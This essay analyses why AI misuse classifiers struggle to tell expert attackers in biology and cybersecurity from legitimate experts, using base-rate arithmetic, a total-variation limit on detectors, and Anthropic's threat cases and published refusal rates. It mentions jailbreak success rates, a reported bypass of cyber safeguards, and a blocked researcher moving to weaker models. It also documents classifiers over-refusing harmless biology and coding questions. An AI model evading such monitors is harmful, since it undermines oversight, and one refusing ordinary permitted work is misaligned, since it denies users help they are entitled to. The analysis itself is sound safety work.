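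Cyber attackers are still difficult to count as a share of experts. Security has no single qualification that marks expertise as the doctorate does in biology, and many skilled people have no degree in the field. AI makes it even harder to tell which attackers are experts. According to Anthropic, a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator each ran multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The company concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

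In one year, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules. Suppose, as an example, that each belonged to a different expert attacker and that these were the only attackers among a million security professionals, a base rate of about 1 in 1,200. The usual detector would catch 824 of them and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 innocent people flagged for each attacker caught. If only a tenth of the 832 were experts, precision would be 0.8%, with about 120 innocent people flagged for each attacker caught.

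The million is invented, and some attackers surely escaped the bans, so neither figure is an estimate of the real rate. Comparing them with the original example still shows how much a higher base rate helps, because there the same detector flags about 1,000 innocent people per attacker.

Confirmed cases also let a developer test a new cyber classifier by running it on the records of known attackers and measuring how many it catches. The result applies only to attackers like those the developer has already found. In biology, the developer has hardly any confirmed attackers to test on.

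### What it means to find no attackers

Suppose a developer thoroughly checks some of its users and finds no attackers. It can conclude that attackers are rare, but how rare depends on how many users it checked.

If a share p of users are attackers, the chance that a random sample of n users contains none is (1 − p) to the power of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make a sample with no attackers even less likely. For small p, the chance is close to e to the power of −np, which equals 5% when np is about 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule limits what we can conclude from a detector's clean record on harmless samples.

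If a developer checks 1,000 users and finds no attackers, it can conclude only that the base rate is probably below 1 in 333. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would have to check 300,000 users. To show that it is below 1 in 3 million, it would have to check 9 million, which is more than the number of wet-lab biologists in the world. The developer could learn more about the yearly rate by following the same people for several years, but even with 150,000 biologists, it would take 60 years to reach 9 million person-years.

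The calculation assumes that the developer recognises every attacker it checks. If it recognises only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). A developer that checked 300,000 users but would have recognised only one attacker in ten could claim a base rate below 1 in 10,000. If it would have recognised only one in a hundred, it could claim only a base rate below 1 in 1,000. A developer that doesn't know d can't calculate a bound.

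A developer is unlikely to know d for expert attackers. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, recommends that researchers use observed misuse as direct evidence. It also warns that many cases will go undetected, and that any analysis will be biased if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones. Skilled attackers have the motive and the ability to look harmless, so experts are probably overrepresented among the undetected cases.

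Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period its report covers. To turn that finding into a bound on the base rate, we would need to know how many users the company examined closely and how often it would have recognised an attacker. Unexamined users don't count towards n.

### A range for the base rate

A defensible range for expert attackers in biology is 1 in 3 million to 1 in 30,000 per year. This range combines the estimates above; no published source gives it. The lower end is Righetti's central figure for trained biologists. His interval extends ten times lower, but it covers only lone attackers and very small groups who want to start an epidemic, while a developer also has to worry about toxins, bacteria and states. The upper end is the highest rate in his survey's range, and is also roughly the rate if a million users included one state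 team of 30.

The next table applies the detector from the million-user example, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, to this range. The last row is the invented cyber case.

| Base rate | Attackers per million users | Precision | Innocent people flagged per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million | 0.3 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 33 | 0.3% | 300 |
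| 1 in 1,200 (cyber) | 832 | 7.6% | 12 |

The true rate in biology could lie outside the range, especially if a state programme had hundreds of scientists using one model. But anywhere within this hundredfold range, more than 99% of the people this detector flags are innocent. For half of them to be attackers, with recall still at 99%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3 million.

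## Why do an expert attacker's questions look like a legitimate expert's?

Catching 99% of attackers while flagging fewer than 1 honest expert in 30,000 requires a signal that nearly all attackers give and almost no honest expert does. Some attackers give themselves away by saying what they want or by asking something that nobody in the profession would ask. But an expert attacker knows what his colleagues ask and can ask only those questions.

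### How skill weakens the signal

Suppose a rule flags anyone who tells the model outright that they want to kill people. As invented figures, say 30% of attackers with no training do so at some point, and 1 in 100,000 legitimate experts writes something similar, perhaps as a joke or in the plot of a novel. The likelihood ratio is then 30% divided by 0.001%, or 30,000. If 1 user in 100,000 is an untrained attacker, the odds that a flagged user is one are about 3 to 10, so precision is 23%.

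If the attackers are experts and only 1 in 1,000 of them ever makes that mistake, the likelihood ratio falls to 100 and precision to 0.1%. The rule also misses 999 of every 1,000 attackers.

If the developer widened the rule to cover advanced virology, it might flag 60% of honest virologists and 60% of attackers with the same training. The ratio of the attackers' rate to the honest virologists' rate would then be 1, and a flagged virologist would be no more likely to be an attacker than one picked at random. The ratio can fall below 1 because attackers, unlike honest virologists, have a reason to avoid words that trigger the filter. If the filter flags 1% of honest virologists and 0.5% of attackers, a flag halves the odds that someone is an attacker.

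Anthropic reports this pattern from its own investigations. It regards open malicious intent as often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because more skilled users can hide their intent in requests that look beneficial. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times reporter Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces, "Hey, I want to build a biological weapon to kill everybody."

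Requests can look ordinary outside biology too. Anthropic investigated a user who was buying goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for help with price quotations and tender documents, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane by itself.

Some highly skilled attackers also reveal their intent. The espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia was highly capable, yet it used Claude to run commands on victims' systems and sort the stolen data. An attacker who wants a model to carry out the attack has to reveal much of what he is doing, while one who wants only advice can do the harmful part elsewhere. In biology, an attacker can keep more of the work out of the model's view because it happens in a laboratory.

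Some safeguards miss specialist requests simply because they look for harmful intent expressed in everyday language. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 631 technical requests for toxin designs to 32 language models. Twenty of the models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. General-purpose filters helped little, but a small classifier trained on biomedical text cut the share of worrying outputs to 0.5% or less on every model and still let harmless requests through.

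A classifier can learn to recognise a dangerous subject in technical language, but the one Quan and colleagues built takes only the request as input. If a toxicologist and an attacker send the same words, it has to treat both requests the same way.

### A limit on every classifier

The same reasoning gives a mathematical limit for groups whose requests are similar but not identical. The limit uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two groups' behaviour differs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it as the largest possible gap between an event's probabilities under two distributions. The distance is 0 if the groups behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps.

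For example, suppose each user sends one request, on one of three subjects:

| Subject of the request | Attackers | Legitimate experts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and literature searches | 25% | 30% |
| Routine laboratory problems | 55% | 60% |
| Advanced virology | 20% | 10% |

The distance is the largest gap between the two groups' shares of requests on any subject or combination of subjects. Advanced virology accounts for 20% of attackers' requests and 10% of legitimate experts' requests. That gap of 10 percentage points is the largest, so the distance is 0.1.

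The limit on a classifier is:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, gives this limit for any detector that has to tell healthy runs from failing ones. The proof takes four steps:

1. A classifier divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Call the flagged set F.
2. Recall is the probability that an attacker's text falls in F. The false-positive rate is the probability that a legitimate expert's text falls in F.
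3. Recall minus the false-positive rate is therefore the gap between the two groups' probabilities for F.
4. The total variation distance is the largest such gap for any set of texts. F is one of those sets, so its gap can't be larger.

The limit also applies to classifiers that flag a borderline text only part of the time, because such a classifier is an average of several fixed rules, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. The limit doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a larger model or more training data can bring a classifier closer to it but never past it.

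Suppose the distance between expert attackers and legitimate experts is 0.1. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% then has a recall of at most 11%. In the million-user example, it catches at most 1.1 of the 10 attackers on average and flags about 10,000 innocent people. To catch 99% of attackers, the classifier needs a false-positive rate of at least 89%, which means flagging at least about 890,000 innocent people.

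The next table shows the best recall possible at a false-positive rate of 1% for several distances.

| Total variation distance | Highest possible recall | Innocent people flagged per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 9,100 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1,100 |
| 0.98 | 99% | 1,000 |

The last row shows the detector from the million-user example. It can have 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate only if attackers and legitimate experts behave almost entirely differently, so the example assumes favorable conditions for detection.

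A classifier can reach the limit, at least at one threshold. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the two error rates of the best possible test add up to 1 minus the distance. This test flags every text that an attacker is more likely to write than a legitimate expert is. To build it, a developer would have to know how often each group writes each text.

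The distance limits how many attackers a classifier can catch, but it doesn't determine how many false alarms come with them. In the table of three subjects, no subject is more than twice as common among attackers as among legitimate experts, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2. Someone flagged for advanced virology has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being an attacker. Suppose instead that 10% of attackers mention a weapon, no legitimate expert ever does, and the two groups otherwise write the same things. The distance is again 0.1, and most attackers still go uncaught. But a rule that flags only mentions of a weapon catches 10% of attackers and no legitimate experts, so its flags are worth acting on.

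Since 2023, researchers have applied the same limit to detectors that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews this work. As language models write more like people, the distance between the two kinds of text shrinks towards 0 and every detector gets worse. More text helps. At a distance of δ, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about 100 if δ is 0.1.

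*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that designers of those detectors can query AI systems and study the output. A developer's misuse team has no comparable supply of writing by expert attackers, and attackers can change how they write once they learn what the classifier flags. The limit is a theorem, but nobody has measured the distance between expert attackers and legitimate experts, so the 0.1 is an invented figure, like the ten attackers.

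Attackers also give up some help by keeping their questions similar to those of legitimate experts. If a weapon requires a step that isn't part of legitimate research, an attacker must either ask about it and stand out or do it without the model. A classifier may therefore deny attackers some of the help they want even if it catches none of them.

### Tests validated on easy cases

A developer can easily miss how similar expert attackers' questions are to legitimate experts' questions, because its test set may contain few from either group. If the harmful examples are blunt requests for weapons and the harmless ones are everyday questions, they will be easier for the classifier to tell apart than the two groups of experts' questions.

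Doctors know this problem as the spectrum effect. As *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* explains, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported it in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, depending for example on how severe the disease was and where in the body it occurred. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly passes, or 100% minus the false-positive rate.)

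Suppose a blood test for cancer actually responds to inflammation. Its makers try it on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers. It flags 95% of the patients and 2% of the volunteers, a likelihood ratio of nearly 50. A hospital then uses the same test on people who come in with a suspicious pain. It flags 60% of those with small, early tumours and 30% of those with an infection that causes the same pain, so the ratio falls to 2.

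Real differences in measured accuracy can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of magnetic resonance imaging for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants, which found accuracy 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms of a rupture. That figure presumably compares odds, since the share of correct readings could hardly rise fourteenfold.

Evaluators can create the problem by discarding doubtful cases. To illustrate this, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* began with 856 blood samples and removed the 241 with mid-range antibody readings, leaving 615 that were all clearly positive or clearly negative. An AI developer does much the same if it drops every request on which its expert reviewers disagree.

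*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons why sensitivity isn't a fixed property of a test. Most tests apply a cut-off to something that varies continuously, and people with the same disease differ in ways that affect the result. Both reasons apply to misuse classifiers, which score each text and flag those above a threshold. So when attackers become rarer, a classifier's likelihood ratio stays the same only if the attackers and the innocent users remain the same kinds of people.

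Misuse classifiers only partly follow the pattern seen in medical tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed among high-risk people typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity among low-risk people. A test moved from low-risk to high-risk people should therefore raise more false alarms but also catch a larger share of the sick. A misuse classifier moved from the general public to professionals also raises more false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues saw their detector's false-positive rate more than triple on harmless sessions that resembled attacks. But the classifier probably catches a smaller share of attackers, because expert attackers are harder to recognise than the novices in the test set. A developer can hire experts to play attackers and measure the drop, but those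 experts have to guess how a real attacker would behave.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report are the closest thing to a public record of the problem. In all five, working scientists used Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

| Research | What raised suspicion | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on a mosquito-borne virus | Work that could make the virus more dangerous, planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
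| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Work that could make the virus spread more easily; hidden location and identity | Blocked the work on stronger models, so it continued on the weakest ones |
| Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | State-linked laboratory; hidden location and identity | Let the application through |
| Collection of animal venoms, with the stated goal of new painkillers | State-supported programme; some of the toxins could incapacitate people | Barely interfered |
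| Redesign of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | State programme; deliberately vague progress reports | Barely interfered |

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The classifier blocked the subject for everybody, so it limited the help without anyone having to know what the researcher wanted.

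Even a classifier that interprets a proposal correctly can fail to identify its author's intent, as the smallpox-family application shows. Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, helped write the application from beginning to end in about an hour. The proposed study aimed to identify which genes let the viruses escape the immune system, and it explicitly focused on weakening the viruses. Anthropic considers the resulting knowledge equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or enhancing its defences.

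The company could not find out the purpose of the mosquito-borne virus research either. Klein told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," though he called such work at a military institution concerning.

Anthropic uses the two toxin cases to illustrate its view that a classifier can't reliably detect intent, and so can't allow the beneficial work while stopping the harmful work. The limit above supports this view if attackers and honest toxicologists write nearly the same things. The cases can't show that they do, because that would require knowing which users were attackers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports the company's policy of offering its strongest biology capabilities only through verified access.

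Outside specialists read the same cases differently. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He goes further than Anthropic, which doesn't claim the scientists meant harm. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also reviewed the report, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens. She warned that they could "hide in plain sight" behind seemingly legitimate research.

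Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, was more cautious. He told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. A military institute's involvement proves little, he said, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. The scientists might have hidden from Anthropic because they worked for a secret programme, or because they wanted the best tools for their work and careers.

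Readers can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries to protect people who may be innocent. Koblentz would need those details to judge the cases. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user of the social network X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the biology cases. Weber and Monarez saw the report early, but neither account of their comments suggests that they examined the underlying conversations.

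### Scientists who don't know what their work is for

Some weapons scientists can't reveal harmful intent because they have none. This was true of most researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme. Anthropic notes that Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became the programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

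Such a programme today might have 1,000 scientists using an AI model, with 30 of them aware of the programme's purpose. A detector that could read minds would find those 30 but clear the other 970, who would go on contributing to the weapon in good faith. Their questions would match those of honest scientists elsewhere because both groups would be asking for the same reasons.

Any flag on those 970 would count as a flag on an innocent user, even if stopping their work prevented a disaster. A developer worried about state programmes therefore has to investigate what a project is for. It may not be able to learn this from any user's intent, because the people who know the project's purpose may never use the model.

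### What the text leaves out

The limit on classifiers applies only to the evidence they receive. *Blind to What They Can Fix* counts everything a monitor sees as evidence, including any reference records. A developer can raise the limit by adding information about the user, even when the texts are identical.

Suppose 3 of the 10 attackers in the million-user example work at military research institutes, as do 1% of legitimate experts, and that both groups write exactly the same things. From the text alone, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate can catch no more than 1% of attackers. With affiliation included, the distance rises to 0.29, and the highest possible recall rises to 30%. The developer can reach that recall by flagging everyone at a military research institute, which would catch 3 attackers but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

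In the first of the five cases, the user's affiliation with the military institute helped prompt Anthropic's investigation. But a user's stated affiliation may be false. Another user presented himself as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, while Anthropic judged that he was associated with a Chinese one.

Concealment is harder to interpret because how strongly it suggests an attacker depends on where the user is. If half of all attackers hide their location, compared with 1% of legitimate experts worldwide, the likelihood ratio is 50, which raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. But in a country where the developer blocks its model, every scientist who uses it has to hide their location. Within that group, which includes the scientists in all five of Anthropic's cases, the ratio is 1, so concealment doesn't help distinguish attackers from legitimate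 experts.

Account history has a similar weakness. In the smallpox-family case, Anthropic found that the account shared infrastructure with a group of banned accounts. This was good evidence against the account's operator, but the operator was a reseller, and the scientist who wanted the grant was only one of its customers.

Conversations can also reveal context that a single question would not. In the first case, the application gave the location where the work would take place. In the venom case, Anthropic learned from information the researcher had shared with Claude that the research belonged to a state-supported programme. The buyer whose requests each looked mundane also had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. People who use a model as an assistant show it documents that they would keep from a stranger,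 so attackers and honest experts probably differ more across a whole record than in one request.

We can't tell from these cases how much larger it is. Anthropic could publish only the cases it found, and it found them because something in the text, the affiliation or the account stood out. An expert attacker with an ordinary employer, an old account and only professional questions would not be among them.

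## What do the published error rates of AI misuse classifiers show?

Anthropic reports that one of its misuse classifiers would have refused 0.05% of the queries it checked, or 1 in 2,000. That is a twentieth of the false-positive rate in the million-user example. But the figure is an average over everyone who used the model, and few of them were virologists, so a classifier can have this low overall rate and still refuse nearly everything a virologist asks.

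The table below collects published rates for several systems. Much of the testing involves jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to give an answer its safeguards should stop. The figures for Anthropic's systems come from two research papers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and from the company's announcements and system cards. Two tests come from outside the big developers. An unnamed tester published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, and *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared eleven older filters and models.

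| System | How often it flags | What it catches | Measured on | What the flag rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% more refusals | Cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations (refusals) | All extra refusals, nearly all of them innocent-user flags |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | 0.05% of queries | Testers found 1 serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts | A month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (refusals) | All refusals, nearly all of them innocent-user flags |
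| Fable 5, all classifiers, June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | In one partner's test, no harmful single-turn cyber request got through | All sessions (fallbacks) | All fallbacks |
| Fable 5, cyber, July 2026 | More flags on harmless coding; no rate | Over 99% of attempts with one known jailbreak | Attempts with that jailbreak | Scope errors |
| Fable 5, biology, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No rate in the announcement | Anthropic's products | All biology fallbacks |
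| Fable 5.1, cyber, September 2026 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5 | "Fully saturates" the test | Anthropic's own harmful examples and samples of defensive work | Scope errors |
| Fable 5, outside test | 43 of 120 questions | Not tested | Academic multiple-choice questions | Innocent-user flags |
| GPT-4 used as a filter | 1.5% of harmless prompts | About 87% of harmful prompts | Prompts collected or written for testing | Scope errors |

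### How to read a refusal rate

The 0.38% in the first row is about 19 conversations out of 5,000. All 5,000 came from users of Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. If 1 in 1,000 was from a professional virologist, the sample contained only about five of them.

Cunningham and colleagues split the classifier's work into two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. They measured the 0.05% rate by running this system in the background on real queries during December 2025. They describe a similar division at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is about biology. A filter like that selects biologists in general, so only the later stage could recognise an attacker among them.

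Anthropic's summary of the research calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, and it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The rest of the 87% may come from a different threshold or sample, and the 2025 figure of 0.38% counted conversations, which can each contain several queries. The new system improved more in its resistance to attack, with testers finding serious jailbreaks about a quarter as often per query as they did against the older design.

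The summary also describes both rates as refusals of harmless queries, but the 0.05% includes refusals of harmful queries too. The difference hardly matters when attackers are rare, because almost all refused queries are then harmless.

A refusal rate also sets an upper limit on precision, even if nobody knows the recall. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 is harmful. A million queries then contain 10 harmful ones, and a classifier that refuses 0.05% of queries refuses 500. Even if it catches all 10, its precision is 2%. Precision can't be higher than the base rate divided by the share of queries it refuses.

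To estimate a likelihood ratio, we need recall and a false-positive rate for the same classifier at the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues come close to providing both for a probe used alone. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded. If the probe itself stopped the other 98.6%, its likelihood ratio is nearly 1,000. With 1 harmful query in 100,000, precision would be about 1%.

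Even that figure probably overstates how well the probe would pick out attackers among experts. It measures how well the probe tells jailbreaks from everyday chat, which is much easier than telling an attacker's virology questions from a legitimate researcher's. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that, on Claude.ai, the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran that test without the extra classifiers it uses in production, so the figure measures only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers' false alarms.

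### Fable 5 from launch to the August update

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it no longer relied on that selection because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the new models outperformed models built specifically for protein tasks at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to carry treatments into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

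The company therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic (2026) explained in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

The launch announcement also stated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covered every subject, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it is consistent with a block on nearly all biology if few sessions involve biology.

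On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way round its cyber safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

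The biology rule stayed broad until 7 August, when Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, students could study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for how often it fails to.

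An 85% cut in fallbacks might not help virologists. Suppose the old classifier caused 100 biology fallbacks a day, 85 for patients and students and 15 for professional researchers. An update that ended all the fallbacks for patients and students but none for researchers would cut the total by 85%. It would still be an improvement. If all the attackers were among the researchers, the classifier would catch as many as before with about a seventh of the false alarms.

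Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. Help Net Security then reported a further 40% drop in biology blocks for Fable 5.2. If the two percentages measure the same thing, about 9% of the blocks at launch remain, but neither percentage measures how many of those affect professionals.

Press reports shortened Anthropic's figures, which makes them hard to reconcile. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* opens by saying that the August update cut "blocked questions" by about 85%, but that figure covers only biology fallbacks. The Decoder wrote that over 95% of sessions were unaffected, which is the launch figure for all the classifiers together. The estimate of roughly 0.03% of traffic in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, applies to a separate restriction on using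 Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, which Anthropic had at first applied without telling users.

None of these figures is the share of biology questions blocked. For the launch, Anthropic describes that share in words, as "almost all".

### An outside test with exam questions

The unnamed tester measured how often Fable 5's safeguards blocked plainly harmless questions. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and gave them to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8, which served as a control. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

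| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to restore a chemical they use up during hard exercise.

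The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects. All 43 blocks fell in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, where the rate was 72%. Including more philosophy questions would have lowered the overall rate without changing how often the classifier blocked biology students.

The rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. The 95% confidence interval for virology runs from about 45% to 92%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* emphasises that high-school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two subjects had the same true rate. Zero blocks in 15 computer-security questions is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

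The test also covers only one point in time, and the tester warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The published write-up is undated and shows no sign of peer review. The results fit Anthropic's description of the launch, and the August update was meant to let through this sort of educational question, so the rate has probably fallen since the test.

If the test measured the launch classifier, most of the 43 blocks flagged innocent users but were not clear scope errors, because Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology. The test also doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks professional virology, because a virologist's questions about a failed experiment have little in common with an exam question. Professional virology remained blocked after the August update.

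### Splitting an average by user group

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a million users, each of whom sends one request. The invented figures below split that average by profession.

| Group | Users | Share flagged | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 8,000 | 94% | 7,520 |
| Other biologists and doctors | 42,000 | 5% | 2,100 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 0.04% | 380 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

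The developer could truthfully report that 99% of users never notice the classifier, even though a virologist would find the model almost useless. Only 1 in 2,500 people outside biology and medicine gets flagged, so a typical user might not believe her complaint.

Suppose 10 of the virologists are attackers and the classifier flags them as often as their colleagues. It catches 9.4 of them on average. Its performance across all users looks quite good, with 94% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and a likelihood ratio of 94. A flag raises the odds that someone is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,060.

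But the whole improvement comes from finding virologists. The share of attackers is 1 in 800 both among all 8,000 virologists and among the 7,520 whom the classifier flags, so a developer that already knew each user's profession would learn nothing from the flag.

An average does put a ceiling on the rate for any group:

rate for a group ≤ average rate ÷ the group's share of traffic

If a classifier flags 1% of all requests and virologists send 0.8% of all requests, it could be flagging every request from virologists. If doctors send 10% of all requests, it can flag at most a tenth of theirs.

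By the same formula, a classifier with the published refusal rate of 0.05% of queries could refuse every query from a group that sends up to 1 in 2,000 of them. Fable 5, which fell back in just under 5% of sessions, could have done so in every session of a group that accounts for almost 1 in 20. Whether it did depends on what each profession asks, and Anthropic could show this by publishing the rate for each field.

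### Restricting a capability or detecting attackers

In the example above, suppose the developer replaces the broad rule with a narrow one against known weapons. The narrow rule flags 300 innocent people in a million, of whom 160 are virologists (2% of all virologists) and 140 are in other professions. Suppose it also catches 90% of untrained attackers, because they have to ask for the basics.

If there are 10 untrained attackers, the narrow rule flags 309 people, including 9 of the attackers, so its precision is about 3%. That is poor, but the rule is still useful as a detector because a team of reviewers could check everyone it flags.

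If 10 expert attackers ask what other virologists ask, the narrow rule catches 2% of them, or 0.2 on average. Returning to the broad rule raises both recall and the false-positive rate among virologists from 2% to 94%. The classifier is no better at telling the two groups apart, because the developer has only chosen to refuse virology.

Such a rule is best understood as a restriction on what the model will do for the public. A pharmacy that keeps a drug behind the counter similarly restricts access without trying to judge which customers are dangerous. The restriction can be worthwhile even when nearly everyone it affects is innocent. It denies each attacker the same help however many there are, and the developer doesn't have to identify them.

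Recall and precision are poor measures of a restriction. It is more useful to ask how much help attackers lose, how easily they can get around the block, and how much useful work honest professionals lose. Anthropic answers the first question for cybersecurity. Its classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of hacking ability, after which Opus 4.8 took over, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The block therefore removes only the extra help that Fable 5.1 would give. Attackers still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, and they can try another company's model too.

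The distinction also affects what a flag means. Under the narrow rule, a flag is weak evidence that the user may be dangerous. Under the broad rule, it means the user is probably a virologist, so a reviewer needs other evidence, such as the military affiliation in the mosquito-borne virus case, before suspecting them.

### The cyber classifiers

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sets out the choice to restrict professional work explicitly. It sorts requests into four categories:

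- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which offer attackers much more than they offer defenders;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, such as fixing known flaws or analysing logs.

Fable 5 blocks the high-risk category for everyone, even though Anthropic calls it "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals". The company writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. Anthropic expects to keep the block until it can better limit access to users it knows to be trustworthy, which is the purpose of verified access.

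Anthropic's recall test follows the same rule. It measures the share of "cyber-harmful" examples that the classifier flags, and that label covers both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers score at the top of the test. But because penetration testing counts as harmful, a classifier gets the same credit for blocking an honest tester as for blocking a criminal. High recall on this test shows that the restriction works, but not whether the classifier can recognise an attacker.

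Anthropic also blocks many requests outside the high-risk category as a "safety margin". These requests are probably harmless, but they resemble harmful ones closely enough that the company would rather block them than risk missing a harmful one. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Security researchers noticed at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads an offensive research team at IBM, as saying the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Another researcher found that even asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

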